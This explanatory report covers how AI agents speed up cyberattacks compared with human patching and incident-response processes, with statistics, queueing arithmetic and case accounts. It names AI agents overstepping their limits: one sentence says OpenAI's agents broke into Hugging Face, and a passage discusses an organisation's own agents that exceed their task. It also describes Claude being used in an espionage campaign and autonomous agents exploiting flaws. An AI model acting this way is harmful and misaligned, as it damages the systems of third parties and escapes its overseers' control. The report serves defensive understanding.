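# Security response times when AI agents act faster than human processes

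## What happens between a security warning and a fix?

Security response time is how long an organisation takes to deal with a weakness or an attack after the first warning. People do most of this work. Someone reads the warning, judges how serious it is, finds the person responsible, gets permission and makes a change, and the sequence commonly takes days or weeks. Organisations adopted these procedures when attackers also worked at human speed, at least in the parts of an attack that require judgement.

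AI agents change the pace of attacks. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out a series of actions without a person directing each one. Given a command line and network access, an agent can look for flaws, exploit them and move to other machines within minutes or hours. It can do this at any time of day, and many copies can run at once.

Organisations receive two kinds of warning and handle them separately, often with different staff. The first concerns a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The flaw may not have caused any harm yet. The second is an alert, a sign that something harmful may be happening now.

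### From a reported flaw to a repaired system

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a VPN gateway, the device that lets a company's staff reach the internal network from home. The researcher reports it privately to the manufacturer, giving it time to write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. The manufacturer's security team then triages the report, which means trying to reproduce the flaw and deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who should act on it. Many reports are mistaken or repeat earlier ones, and engineers who worked on every report would have little time for repairs.

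If the report is confirmed, the manufacturer or another authorised body assigns the flaw a CVE identifier, a public number made up of the year and a serial number. The identifier lets everyone refer to the same flaw and lets scanning software look for it. The manufacturer usually adds a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. The basic score does not account for where a particular customer has installed the gateway, so many organisations also rank flaws by their own methods.

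The manufacturer then publishes the identifier, the score and the patch. Attackers read these notices too, and *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that risk usually rises at this point because attackers become more likely to develop an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Sometimes attackers already have one. A vulnerability that they exploit before a patch is publicly available is called a zero-day.

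The company that owns the gateway now has to act. Its scanner matches the new CVE identifier against an inventory of the company's equipment and opens a ticket, which assigns the finding to an owner and tracks it until someone closes it. A security analyst sets the deadline, but the ticket's owner is normally an engineer on the network team, because security staff seldom run the systems they inspect. This division keeps the people who know a system in charge of changing it, and it means the analyst has to ask them for the fix.

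The engineer installs the patch on a test machine first, since a patch can break the software around it. The patch then goes through change approval, the review an organisation requires before anyone alters a live system. A change manager or a committee checks that the engineer can undo the change, that no other team is working on the same equipment and that the affected departments know about the patch. The business side picks the maintenance window, a period when it can tolerate an outage, perhaps a Sunday night. The engineer deploys the patch in that window. The ticket stays open until the security team has scanned the gateway again, because an installation can fail silently or take effect only after a restart.

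Souppaya and Scarfone describe a frequent divide over patching. Business owners may see planned downtime and a risk of unplanned downtime, while security managers see an exposed system. The reasons they list for delay include testing the patch, waiting for a scheduled outage, updating other software that interacts with the patched product, training staff and installing more urgent patches first. There may also be no patch to install, because a manufacturer can take months to produce one or may have stopped supporting the product.

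The company has other choices while it waits. Souppaya and Scarfone say it can accept the risk, mitigate it, transfer it (by buying insurance, for instance) or avoid it by removing the software. They count patching as mitigation, but security teams often use the word only for measures that block or limit an exploit without repairing the flaw, such as closing a port or switching off a feature. That narrower sense is the useful one when time is short. NIST's *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems* (2022) treats routine and emergency patching separately, and covers isolation and other emergency mitigations as alternatives to a patch. An emergency process usually has the same steps but involves fewer people, and somebody must still decide that the case is an emergency.

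### From an alert to a contained incident

Suppose next that the company has not yet patched the gateway. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, its monitoring software flags an account that has logged in through the gateway and is copying an unusual number of files. Software does most detection of this kind, but an analyst in the security operations centre, the team that watches alerts, does the triage. Most alerts have innocent explanations, and in this case an employee may be working late.

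If the analyst finds no such explanation, they assign a severity level from the company's own scale. The company has already decided whom the analyst may wake at each level. A low-severity alert becomes a ticket for the next working day. A high-severity alert triggers a page, an urgent notification that the on-call engineer is expected to answer at any hour. The engineer acknowledges the page, looks at the evidence and, if the problem is beyond their knowledge or powers, escalates the alert by passing it to people with more expertise or authority, following rules based on its severity.

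Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, for example by isolating machines or revoking credentials. Who may order a measure usually depends on its size. An on-call engineer can often disable one account without asking. Disconnecting the gateway would cut off every employee who works remotely, so that decision tends to go to an incident commander or a senior manager, who has to weigh a possible theft against a certain outage. Companies restrict this decision because acting on a false alarm does real damage. During recovery, the system owners rebuild machines, replace passwords and restore data, the security team confirms that the intruder has gone, and the business owner agrees to reopen the service.

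*Implementing NIST Incident Response in the Cloud Era*, by the security company Wiz, lists the four phases of incident response in NIST's older guidance as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. NIST has since replaced that guidance with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which spreads incident response across all of an organisation's risk management. Many teams still use the four phases.

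### The clocks

Five intervals recur in discussions of response time.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | someone publicly discloses the vulnerability, or the manufacturer releases the patch, depending on the source | the first known exploitation occurs |
| Time to remediate | the organisation learns of the vulnerability | the organisation has fixed it on the affected systems |
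| Time to detect | the intruder's first unauthorised action occurs | the organisation notices |
| Time to acknowledge | the alert or page goes out | a person takes responsibility for it |
| Time to contain | the organisation detects the incident | the incident has stopped spreading |

Attackers control the first clock, and defenders control the other four. If exploitation starts five days after disclosure and the company finishes patching on day 40, the gateway has been open to attack for 35 days, unless a mitigation protected it for part of that time. Time to remediate doesn't account for mitigations, so it can overstate the danger. Time to acknowledge can make a team look faster than it is, because an engineer can stop that clock by pressing a button on a phone without starting work on the problem.

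Published figures also measure from different starting points. Some analysts count time to contain from the intruder's first action, so it includes the time to detect, which can be the longest stage. The *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), an annual study by the US telecoms company Verizon, found that intruders had been inside for a median of 24 days before discovery, down from 30 days two editions earlier. Those figures leave out breaches that the attackers announced themselves, usually to press for a ransom. These made up 96% of the cases with a known method of discovery, so the 24-day median covers a small and unusual group of 248 breaches.

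### Work and waiting

The gateway repair takes little hands-on work. In an example with invented numbers, triage takes half an hour, testing three hours, the change request one hour, installation one hour and verification half an hour, for a total of six hours. The company holds a triage meeting and a change committee meeting once a week, and has a maintenance window once a month. A ticket that arrives at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between dates, which is three and a half days for each weekly meeting and about 15 days for the window. The repair therefore involves about 22 days of waiting and six hours of work, so work takes up roughly 1% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to any process with fixed meeting dates. Engineers who worked twice as fast would save three hours, while a weekly maintenance window would save more than eleven days.

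Batching of this kind is sensible in itself, because one restart for ten patches disrupts the business less than ten restarts, and a committee that meets weekly can compare changes that might conflict. Software vendors also batch their patches. Microsoft, for example, releases most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month.

Office hours add a second delay. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so an alert that arrives at a random time will probably come when nobody is working. A ticket opened at 5 p.m. on a Friday goes unread for 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. On-call rotas shorten the delay for severe alerts, but people who are woken every night stop responding carefully, so companies keep the threshold for paging high and leave less severe alerts until morning.

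Approval also takes longer when reviewers sign off one after another. Suppose the security team, the system owner, the network team and the change manager each reply within one working day, though each may spend only ten minutes reading the request. Approval takes up to four days if each waits for the one before, and up to one day if all four review at once. An objection from the last reviewer can also send the request back to the first.

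### How long organisations take to patch

The most widely cited baseline for remediation comes from the following year's edition of the same study, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), which examined patching in more than 13,000 organisations. It counted only flaws in the KEV catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The catalog had more than 1,500 entries in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Every organisation has the strongest reason to fix the flaws in it, so the results provide little information about how long ordinary patches take.

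Organisations fully remediated 26% of the KEV flaws that scanners found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They partly remediated another 58% and left 16% entirely unpatched, up from 12%. A company that patches 499 of 500 affected laptops has only partly remediated the flaw. The 2025 figures include both old and new flaws, provided they were in the KEV catalog by the end of that year.

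The median time from detection to a full fix was 43 days. Verizon compares this with 32 days for the previous year, and news coverage repeated the comparison, but the two figures do not appear to cover the same set of flaws. In the 2025 edition, Verizon gave a median of 38 days for the whole KEV catalog and 32 days for a subset of edge devices, machines such as VPN gateways that stand between an internal network and the internet. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic, reported the same split at the time. Unless Verizon recalculated the older number, the real rise was five days, from 38 to 43. The drop from 38% to 26% is comparable across years because both percentages cover the full catalog. The median probably understates the delay, because it leaves out flaws that companies never finish patching.

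A second dataset in the 2026 edition tracks instances, each of which is one flaw on one machine. The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion records covering four years. After a week, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open, regardless of the year or the organisation's maturity. After 28 days, 35% were still open, compared with 27% a year earlier, and about 9% looked likely to stay open indefinitely. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, reports that the median time from detection to closure held steady at nine days. Part of the gap between nine days and 43 arises because an instance closes when one machine is fixed, while a full fix requires fixing every affected machine.

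Volume explains much of the decline. The dataset grew from 68.7 million instances for 2022 to 527.3 million for 2025, while Verizon says the number of organisations did not vary significantly from year to year. In 2025, defenders patched 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024, but the share patched that early fell from 17% to 12%. Verizon's analysts suggest that the first-week figure, which has changed little, may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for remediation, a limit on how fast it can happen. Abbasi attributes the limit to human triage, change windows and approval gates. That explanation is consistent with the waiting time these steps add, but Qualys sells automated remediation and so has a commercial interest in it, and closing dates alone cannot show whether a ticket spent its three weeks in a queue, in testing or forgotten.

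Organisations were already this slow before AI agents sped up attacks. The 2026 edition covers breaches up to October 2025. Attackers were using AI by then, but mostly to build malware around well-known techniques; less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon observed involved uncommon ones. Among the KEV flaws under near-daily attack, 80% had CVE identifiers before 2024, which gave organisations about two years' notice. Attackers did not need AI agents to exploit flaws that old, and exploiting vulnerabilities still became the most common way into a victim's systems, at 31% of breaches.

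### Attackers' agents and an organisation's own

Fast agents strain these procedures in two situations. In the first, an outside attacker uses agents. The defender cannot switch them off and does not know their instructions, so the outcome depends on whether a patch reaches the defender's systems before the exploit does, and on how quickly someone notices and contains an intrusion.

When an organisation's own agents exceed their task, the organisation holds the credentials and the logs, and it can halt the agents with a command that stops a single running agent or a whole class of agent workloads. In principle, this is a much stronger position than facing an outside attack. But the agent starts inside, with access that somebody granted it, and its first wrong step may look like ordinary work to the analyst on duty. The delay then comes from recognising the problem and finding a person with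 the authority to halt the agent. If the agent reaches another organisation's network in the meantime, the staff there face an outside attack, and the power to halt the agent belongs to a company they may not yet have identified.

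## How fast do attacks move when AI agents run them?

Attackers often exploit a flaw before its manufacturer has released a patch, and criminals who get into a network now take about half an hour, on average, to reach a second machine. AI agents have carried out some of the fastest attacks on record, but the published averages had been falling for years before attackers had agents. These averages also measure different intervals, so one organisation can correctly report a time to exploit of minus seven days while another correctly reports 80 days.

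### From disclosure to first exploitation

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw was −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch. The estimate comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, which works with Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the team that tracks attackers. It covers only flaws with evidence of exploitation and uses the earliest exploitation that analysts can date.

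The mean time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 44 days in 2020 and early 2021, then to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports five days for 2023, and its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024.

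The average can be negative because the time is counted from the patch. Attackers exploit a zero-day before the patch exists, so each zero-day enters the average as a negative number. Flaws first exploited after the patch, called n-days, enter as positive numbers. In an invented example of ten flaws, attackers exploit six of them 20 days before the patch and the other four 5, 10, 15 and 20 days after it. The sum is −120 plus 50, or −70, so the mean is −7 days. The mean for the four n-days alone is 12.5 days, which is more useful to a company waiting for its maintenance window.

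The mean can also change while attackers' speed stays the same. If investigators discover that attackers had been using one of the six zero-days for 120 days instead of 20, the mean falls from −7 to −17. It also falls when a manufacturer takes longer to write a patch, because days are counted from the patch date. A shift from n-days towards zero-days lowers the mean too, and one occurred in 2023, when 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's analysis (70%) were zero-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) gives the earlier share as 61% to 62%.

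The five-day figure for 2023 also depends on excluding extreme values. Mandiant's analysts removed 15 outliers before calculating it, and *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) gives a mean of 47 days with them included. According to a Google Cloud analysis, victims often do not publish the date of the first attack, and some attacks go unnoticed at first, so the true dates are probably earlier than the recorded ones, which would lower the average.

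Even so, attackers got faster. The mean time to exploit fell from 44 days to 32 between the second and third periods in the series, even though the mix of zero-days and n-days hardly changed. Attackers exploited 12% of the 41 n-days of 2023 within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. CPO Magazine says these shares were higher than in earlier years, but that better detection may explain part of the change.

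VulnCheck, a company that sells exploit data, keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, separate from CISA's KEV catalog. It measures the time from publication of the CVE identifier to the earliest evidence of exploitation. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median of 80 days for the 495 flaws added to the list in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use, and 92 of the 495 were more than two years old by then. Mandiant's 2023 set held only flaws disclosed that year. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap between −7 and 80 days.

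VulnCheck's underlying counts suggest that attackers did not speed up by a third, despite the drop from 120 days to 80. Exploitation had begun by the 31st day after publication for 38% of the 2025 flaws and 39% of the 2026 flaws. The share of flaws first exploited more than two years after publication changed more, falling from 26% to 19%. The share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, which is roughly its 2024 level.

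*State of Exploitation 2026*, VulnCheck's previous report (Garrity, 2026), uses the date a CVE record is published as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). For instance, a manufacturer may release a patch some days before the CVE record appears. An attack between those two dates counts as exploitation before publication, even though a patch existed.

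The Zero Day Clock shows the steepest decline. Sergej Epp, chief information security officer of the security company Sysdig, created the website to track the same interval. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* quotes the site's medians as 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021, from 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports that the interval has since fallen to about a day and is projected to fall towards one minute.

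The Zero Day Clock measures time to exploit (TTE) from a vulnerability's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest timestamp in any of the Clock's exploit sources. Epp sets negative values to zero before taking the median, so the median cannot be negative. The projection is an exponential curve, TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018)), where *a* is the fitted value for 2018 and *b* is the rate of decline. The medians for 2018 and 2021 imply a *b* of about 0.74, or a halving every 11 months. Any curve of this form approaches zero, whatever caused the decline, so the one-minute forecast depends on the past trend continuing and is not separate evidence that it will.

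Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticizes the site for not defining its key terms. A reader cannot tell whether "exploit" means code that works once in a laboratory, code that works reliably, or an attack on a real victim. Jericho also points out that almost nobody was tracking known exploitation in 2018, when the series begins. Neither CISA's catalog nor VulnCheck existed then. If attackers used a flaw from early 2018 within a week, but the first surviving record of an attack dated from late 2021, the data would show an interval of more than 1,300 days.

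If the yearly medians group flaws by disclosure date, recent years have the opposite bias. No one can have observed a two-year delay yet for a flaw disclosed in 2026, so the slow cases are still missing. VulnCheck marks its recent groups as incomplete for this reason. Attackers may well have sped up since 2018, but the fall from 771 days is a poor measure of how much.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Published figure |
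|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First exploitation with a known date | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Mean: about −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 495 flaws of any age, newly listed as exploited | Median: 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication in the US database | Earliest timestamp from its exploit sources | Flaws with a known exploit | Median, with negatives set to zero: 771 days (2018), 84 days (2021) |

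The choice between mean and median matters even within one dataset. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports that the median time until a flaw enters CISA's KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5, while the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. A few slow cases pull the mean far above the median. Both figures also depend on how quickly CISA lists a flaw, as well as how quickly attackers act.

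### Building an exploit

Laboratory tests show more directly what language models can do with a disclosed flaw. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Saad Ullah and colleagues gave a team of AI agents 841 flaws disclosed in 2024 and 2025. The agents had to rebuild the vulnerable software from public information and produce an exploit that passed an automated check. They succeeded with 428 flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* (2025), Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported producing exploits in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar each. They demonstrated little more than a dozen exploits, so their results are better evidence of speed than of the success rate.

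Both experiments ran on test systems with no defender watching. A real attacker also has to find organisations that run the vulnerable version and get past their other defences, and an episode from August 2026 gives a sense of the extra time this takes. OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) relays GTIG's account of what happened after attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Researchers had working exploits made with AI within a day. Four days later, an attacker who had probably also used AI launched exploits against hundreds of organisations. Even an emergency patching process would struggle with a margin of four days, and the median full fix for flaws in the KEV catalog takes 43 days.

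GTIG has since found a system that handles the whole sequence. Its agents studied newly released patches for popular web applications, worked out what each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that GTIG had never before seen attackers automate finding and exploiting flaws without a human in the loop. GTIG's analysts found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed. The server also held data stolen from victims, so the system was more than a prototype, although the operator called it a pilot in their notes.

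Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026) explains why attackers get more from AI on n-days than on zero-days. An agent looking for an unknown flaw has to search an entire program, but a patch narrows the search to the lines that changed. AI also reduces the work of using what the patch reveals.

Much of the exploit code that models produce still does not work. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, according to Help Net Security. Defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

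### Inside the network

Once an attacker has a foothold, the usual measure of speed is breakout time, the interval between first access and the move to another machine. The best-known figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike, whose latest annual report gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest case of 27 seconds, according to Vicarius' *AI is now rewriting the rules of vulnerability exploitation*. The report describes this as 65% faster than in 2024, which means the 2024 average was 48 minutes and the time itself fell by about 40%. CrowdStrike's earlier reports gave 98 minutes for 2021 and 62 minutes for 2023, so breakout times were shrinking well before AI agents could have contributed much.

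Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection, so the groups no longer have to arrange a sale. The damage begins later than the hand-off. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection.

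Other attackers stay slow on purpose, because someone who wants to read a company's mail for months gains little from finishing in an hour. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time intruders spent inside a network before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of espionage and North Korean workers who had obtained IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of intrusion had a median of 122 days.

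In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation or which data to take. At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

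The percentage refers to work, not time saved. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Claude would also have had to wait for their approvals, much as an engineer waits for a change manager. Anthropic's response also ran at human speed. Although the company held the account records and could ban the users, it spent ten days mapping the full extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them.

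Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives the clearest minute-by-minute record of an intrusion run by an AI agent. The intrusion, on 10 May 2026, began with a published flaw in marimo, a tool for running code in a web browser. The attacker took cloud credentials from the first machine, used them to obtain a key to an internal gateway, and copied a database behind it.

Clark says the whole chain took less than an hour, but his timestamps run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, nearly 69 minutes. The record shows no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials, so the attacker was active for about 21 minutes. The last stage, in which eight sessions ran through the gateway and copied the database, took 113 seconds.

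Sysdig's team saw only the commands and inferred that an agent had written them. The commands included guesses about the database, such as the name of a table that the most likely application does not have. Their output was formatted for another program to read, and one contained a stray note in Chinese that Clark translates as "See what else we can do." A prepared script would not have improvised like this, and a person could hardly have typed so much across several connections at once. The inference is reasonable for the later stages, but the cause of the 48-minute gap is still unknown. It could have been due to a person moving the credentials from one tool to another.

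Attacks run by agents can also start quickly and take days to finish. OKDiario mentions attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers used an agent-based tool and established themselves within two minutes, but took another three to four days to gain control of the network. A defender who missed the first two minutes still had time to prevent most of the damage.

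### Speed, copies and working hours

The speed of each action is only part of an agent's advantage, and perhaps the least novel part. In the last stage of the Sysdig case, a new block of commands arrived about every ten seconds. That is faster than a person can read a result and decide what to do next, but an ordinary script is faster still. An unexpected problem, such as a missing file, tends to make a script fail, and the attack then stops until a person rewrites it. An agent reads the error and tries another approach. Clark says the change is more in cost than in capability, because attackers no longer have to write a new script for each target.

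Running many copies of an agent at once lets one operator attack 30 organisations, or hundreds, in the time that one attack takes. It speeds up a single intrusion much less, because each step needs the result of the one before. In the Sysdig case, the attacker could not have used the gateway before obtaining the key, however many agents were available. Simultaneous attacks also mean that many organisations need the same patch and the same outside experts on the same day.

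Unlike human attackers, agents also don't need to sleep. The system that GTIG found ran around the clock, according to Hindustan Times.

In a hypothetical example, a person who takes one action a minute for eight hours completes 480 actions a day. An agent that takes one every ten seconds for 24 hours completes 8,640, or 18 times as many, because it acts six times as fast and works three times as long. Ten copies of the agent would complete 180 times as many actions as the person, but only if the work divides into separate tasks. Agents can have these advantages without a criminal operator, as OpenAI's own agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

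### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

AI probably accounted for little of the increase in attack speed until the end of 2025. Mandiant's mean time to exploit a vulnerability had already fallen from 63 days to five by 2023, when language models could not run an intrusion by themselves. Criminal groups also began handing off access to each other faster because they cooperated more closely. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says that attackers used AI to become more productive, especially in reconnaissance, deceiving staff and writing malware, but it attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures.

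The statistics for 2026 are harder to interpret. Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG) *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) argues that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), its evidence is mostly monthly counts, with no average time to exploit. GTIG recorded 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from about 10.6 a month to 17.6. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so n-days, by subtraction, rose from fewer than three a month to more than six.

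This pattern is what we would expect if AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits, which GTIG's analysts offer as a possible explanation. Another possibility is that attackers had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures doubled between January and August. The numbers are also small. GTIG saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and its analysts caution in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) that manufacturers' release schedules and single campaigns can sway the monthly counts. August alone had 22 zero-days, about a quarter of the eight-month total.

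Individual cases don't settle the question either. An AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. But the only confirmed use of AI was by defenders, to find the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google considers such exploitation an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

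VulnCheck is more sceptical. It found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for flaws in general. It calls the impact so far "real but modest". Its comparison tests whether AI-discovered flaws attract more attacks, but it does not measure how often attackers use AI to exploit flaws that somebody else found, which GTIG's analysts suspect is happening.

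VulnCheck's dataset ends in June 2026 and GTIG's in August, before most of the evidence on agents begins. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a free agent-based security testing tool, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. GTIG published its discovery of the fully automated system three days later. The recorded cases show that agents can take an attack from patch to exploit, or from one stolen password to a database, with little or no human help. Neither these cases nor the averages yet show how common such attacks are.

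GTIG's analysts say these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. According to Help Net Security, the analysts expect the tools to become stealthier and need less human involvement as the models improve.

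## Why do tickets pile up when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them?

Tickets pile up because AI has made flaws much quicker to find, while people still do most of the checking, reporting and repairing. Defenders, like attackers, use AI agents to search software for flaws, and each flaw an agent finds adds to that work. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, which spent the spring of 2026 using its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse. The people who maintain and patch this software are often volunteers.

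### Anthropic's open-source disclosures

Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could exploit flaws as well as find them. It gave about 50 partners access so they could repair their own software, and it scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, the company or one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each finding, reassesses its severity, checks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, which Anthropic sends them directly.

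The May counts below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and The Decoder. The November counts come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and include findings by other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
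| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By 22 May, maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports and visibly patched 6%. The security company Tuskira analysed the first 63 days of disclosures and found that the median time to acknowledge a report was about five hours, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Most of the delay therefore came later, in writing, testing and releasing fixes. By November the acknowledged share had fallen to 71%, so replies were lagging too.

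Tuskira (2026) overstates the checking by calling all 1,596 vulnerabilities verified. Only 467 of the reports had outside review before they were sent, and the 90.8% figure applies to the findings that the firms examined. That figure also includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because normal use never reaches the affected code, so some of the reports that look open will never lead to a patch.

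The patch count is a lower bound because maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic has to find those fixes by scanning the code again. Of the 97 patches known in May, 88 had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) preserved. The count is also a poor guide to how many users are safe, because a patch protects only those who have installed it.

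The low number made some readers suspicious. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Part of Anthropic's explanation was that it was too early to judge. Finders conventionally wait 90 days before publishing an unpatched flaw, and most of that period remained.

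Timing explains only part of the shortfall. By November, every report from May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches known by then had gone to those first 1,596 reports, only 39% of the reports would have had a patch, and some of the patches surely went to later reports. Silent fixes and duplicates could raise the percentage, but they would have to be very common to close the gap.

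### The arithmetic of a growing queue

Over the 63 days that Tuskira studied, 1,596 reports arrived and maintainers patched 97. That is about 25 arrivals and 1.5 repairs a day. The backlog grows by the difference between the two rates:

backlog after 63 days = (25.3 − 1.5) × 63 ≈ 1,500 reports

At 1.5 repairs a day, those 1,500 reports would take about 1,000 days to clear, even if no more arrived. With ten times the repair capacity, maintainers would patch about 15 flaws a day against 25 new reports, so the backlog would still grow by ten a day and pass 600 in nine weeks. Repairs would have to run 16.5 times as fast to keep up with new reports.

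People who manage queues often use Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

L = λ × W

Here *L* is the average number of items in the system, *λ* (lambda) is the average number arriving per day, and *W* is the average number of days each one stays. If nine tickets arrive a day and each stays open for one day on average, about nine are open at any time. The law holds no matter what order people handle the tickets in.

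Little's law requires a stable queue, where departures keep up with arrivals in the long run, so that *L* and *W* settle at fixed averages. This queue has no fixed average wait, so dividing the 1,500 open reports by 25 arrivals a day gives a wrong estimate of 60 days. If maintainers worked in order of arrival, a report that came in on day 10 would wait about five months, and one from day 60 would wait about two and a half years.

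A queue can also become very long even when a team can fix tickets faster than they arrive. In the simplest textbook model, where tickets arrive at random and repair times vary at random, the average time a ticket stays open is 1 / (μ − λ), where *μ* (mu) is the number of tickets the team can fix per day and *λ* (lambda) is the number that arrive per day. If a team can fix ten a day and receives nine, each ticket stays open for one day on average. If arrivals rise by a tenth, to 9.9 a day, the average becomes ten days and the average number of open tickets rises from 9 to 99. A security team that was coping last year may therefore fall far behind after only a small increase in findings.

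Published repair times can hide a growing queue if they leave out flaws that are still unpatched, as Verizon's median does. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average, but at the time maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported.

Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched a little over three flaws a day, twice the spring rate, but about 21 new reports arrived each day. The backlog tripled to 4,458, almost four years of work at the new rate. These rates are approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November totals, so subtracting the May totals from them understates arrivals. On these figures, a tenfold increase in repairs would now be enough to outpace new reports and clear the backlog in about 13 months.

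The totals combine hundreds of separate queues. In May the reports covered 281 projects, with an average of fewer than six reports per project. A volunteer who has finished the fixes for one project usually can't repair another project's code. Some maintainers have probably fixed everything they received while others have fallen years behind, and the combined ratio doesn't show this difference.

The model also found flaws faster than the 25 a day that were reported. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits its disclosures, and by November more than 28,000 candidates had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. How long the supply of flaws lasts depends on how many the software contains. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, HackerOne, which runs a platform where companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, suggests estimating that number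 with a method ecologists use to count fish.

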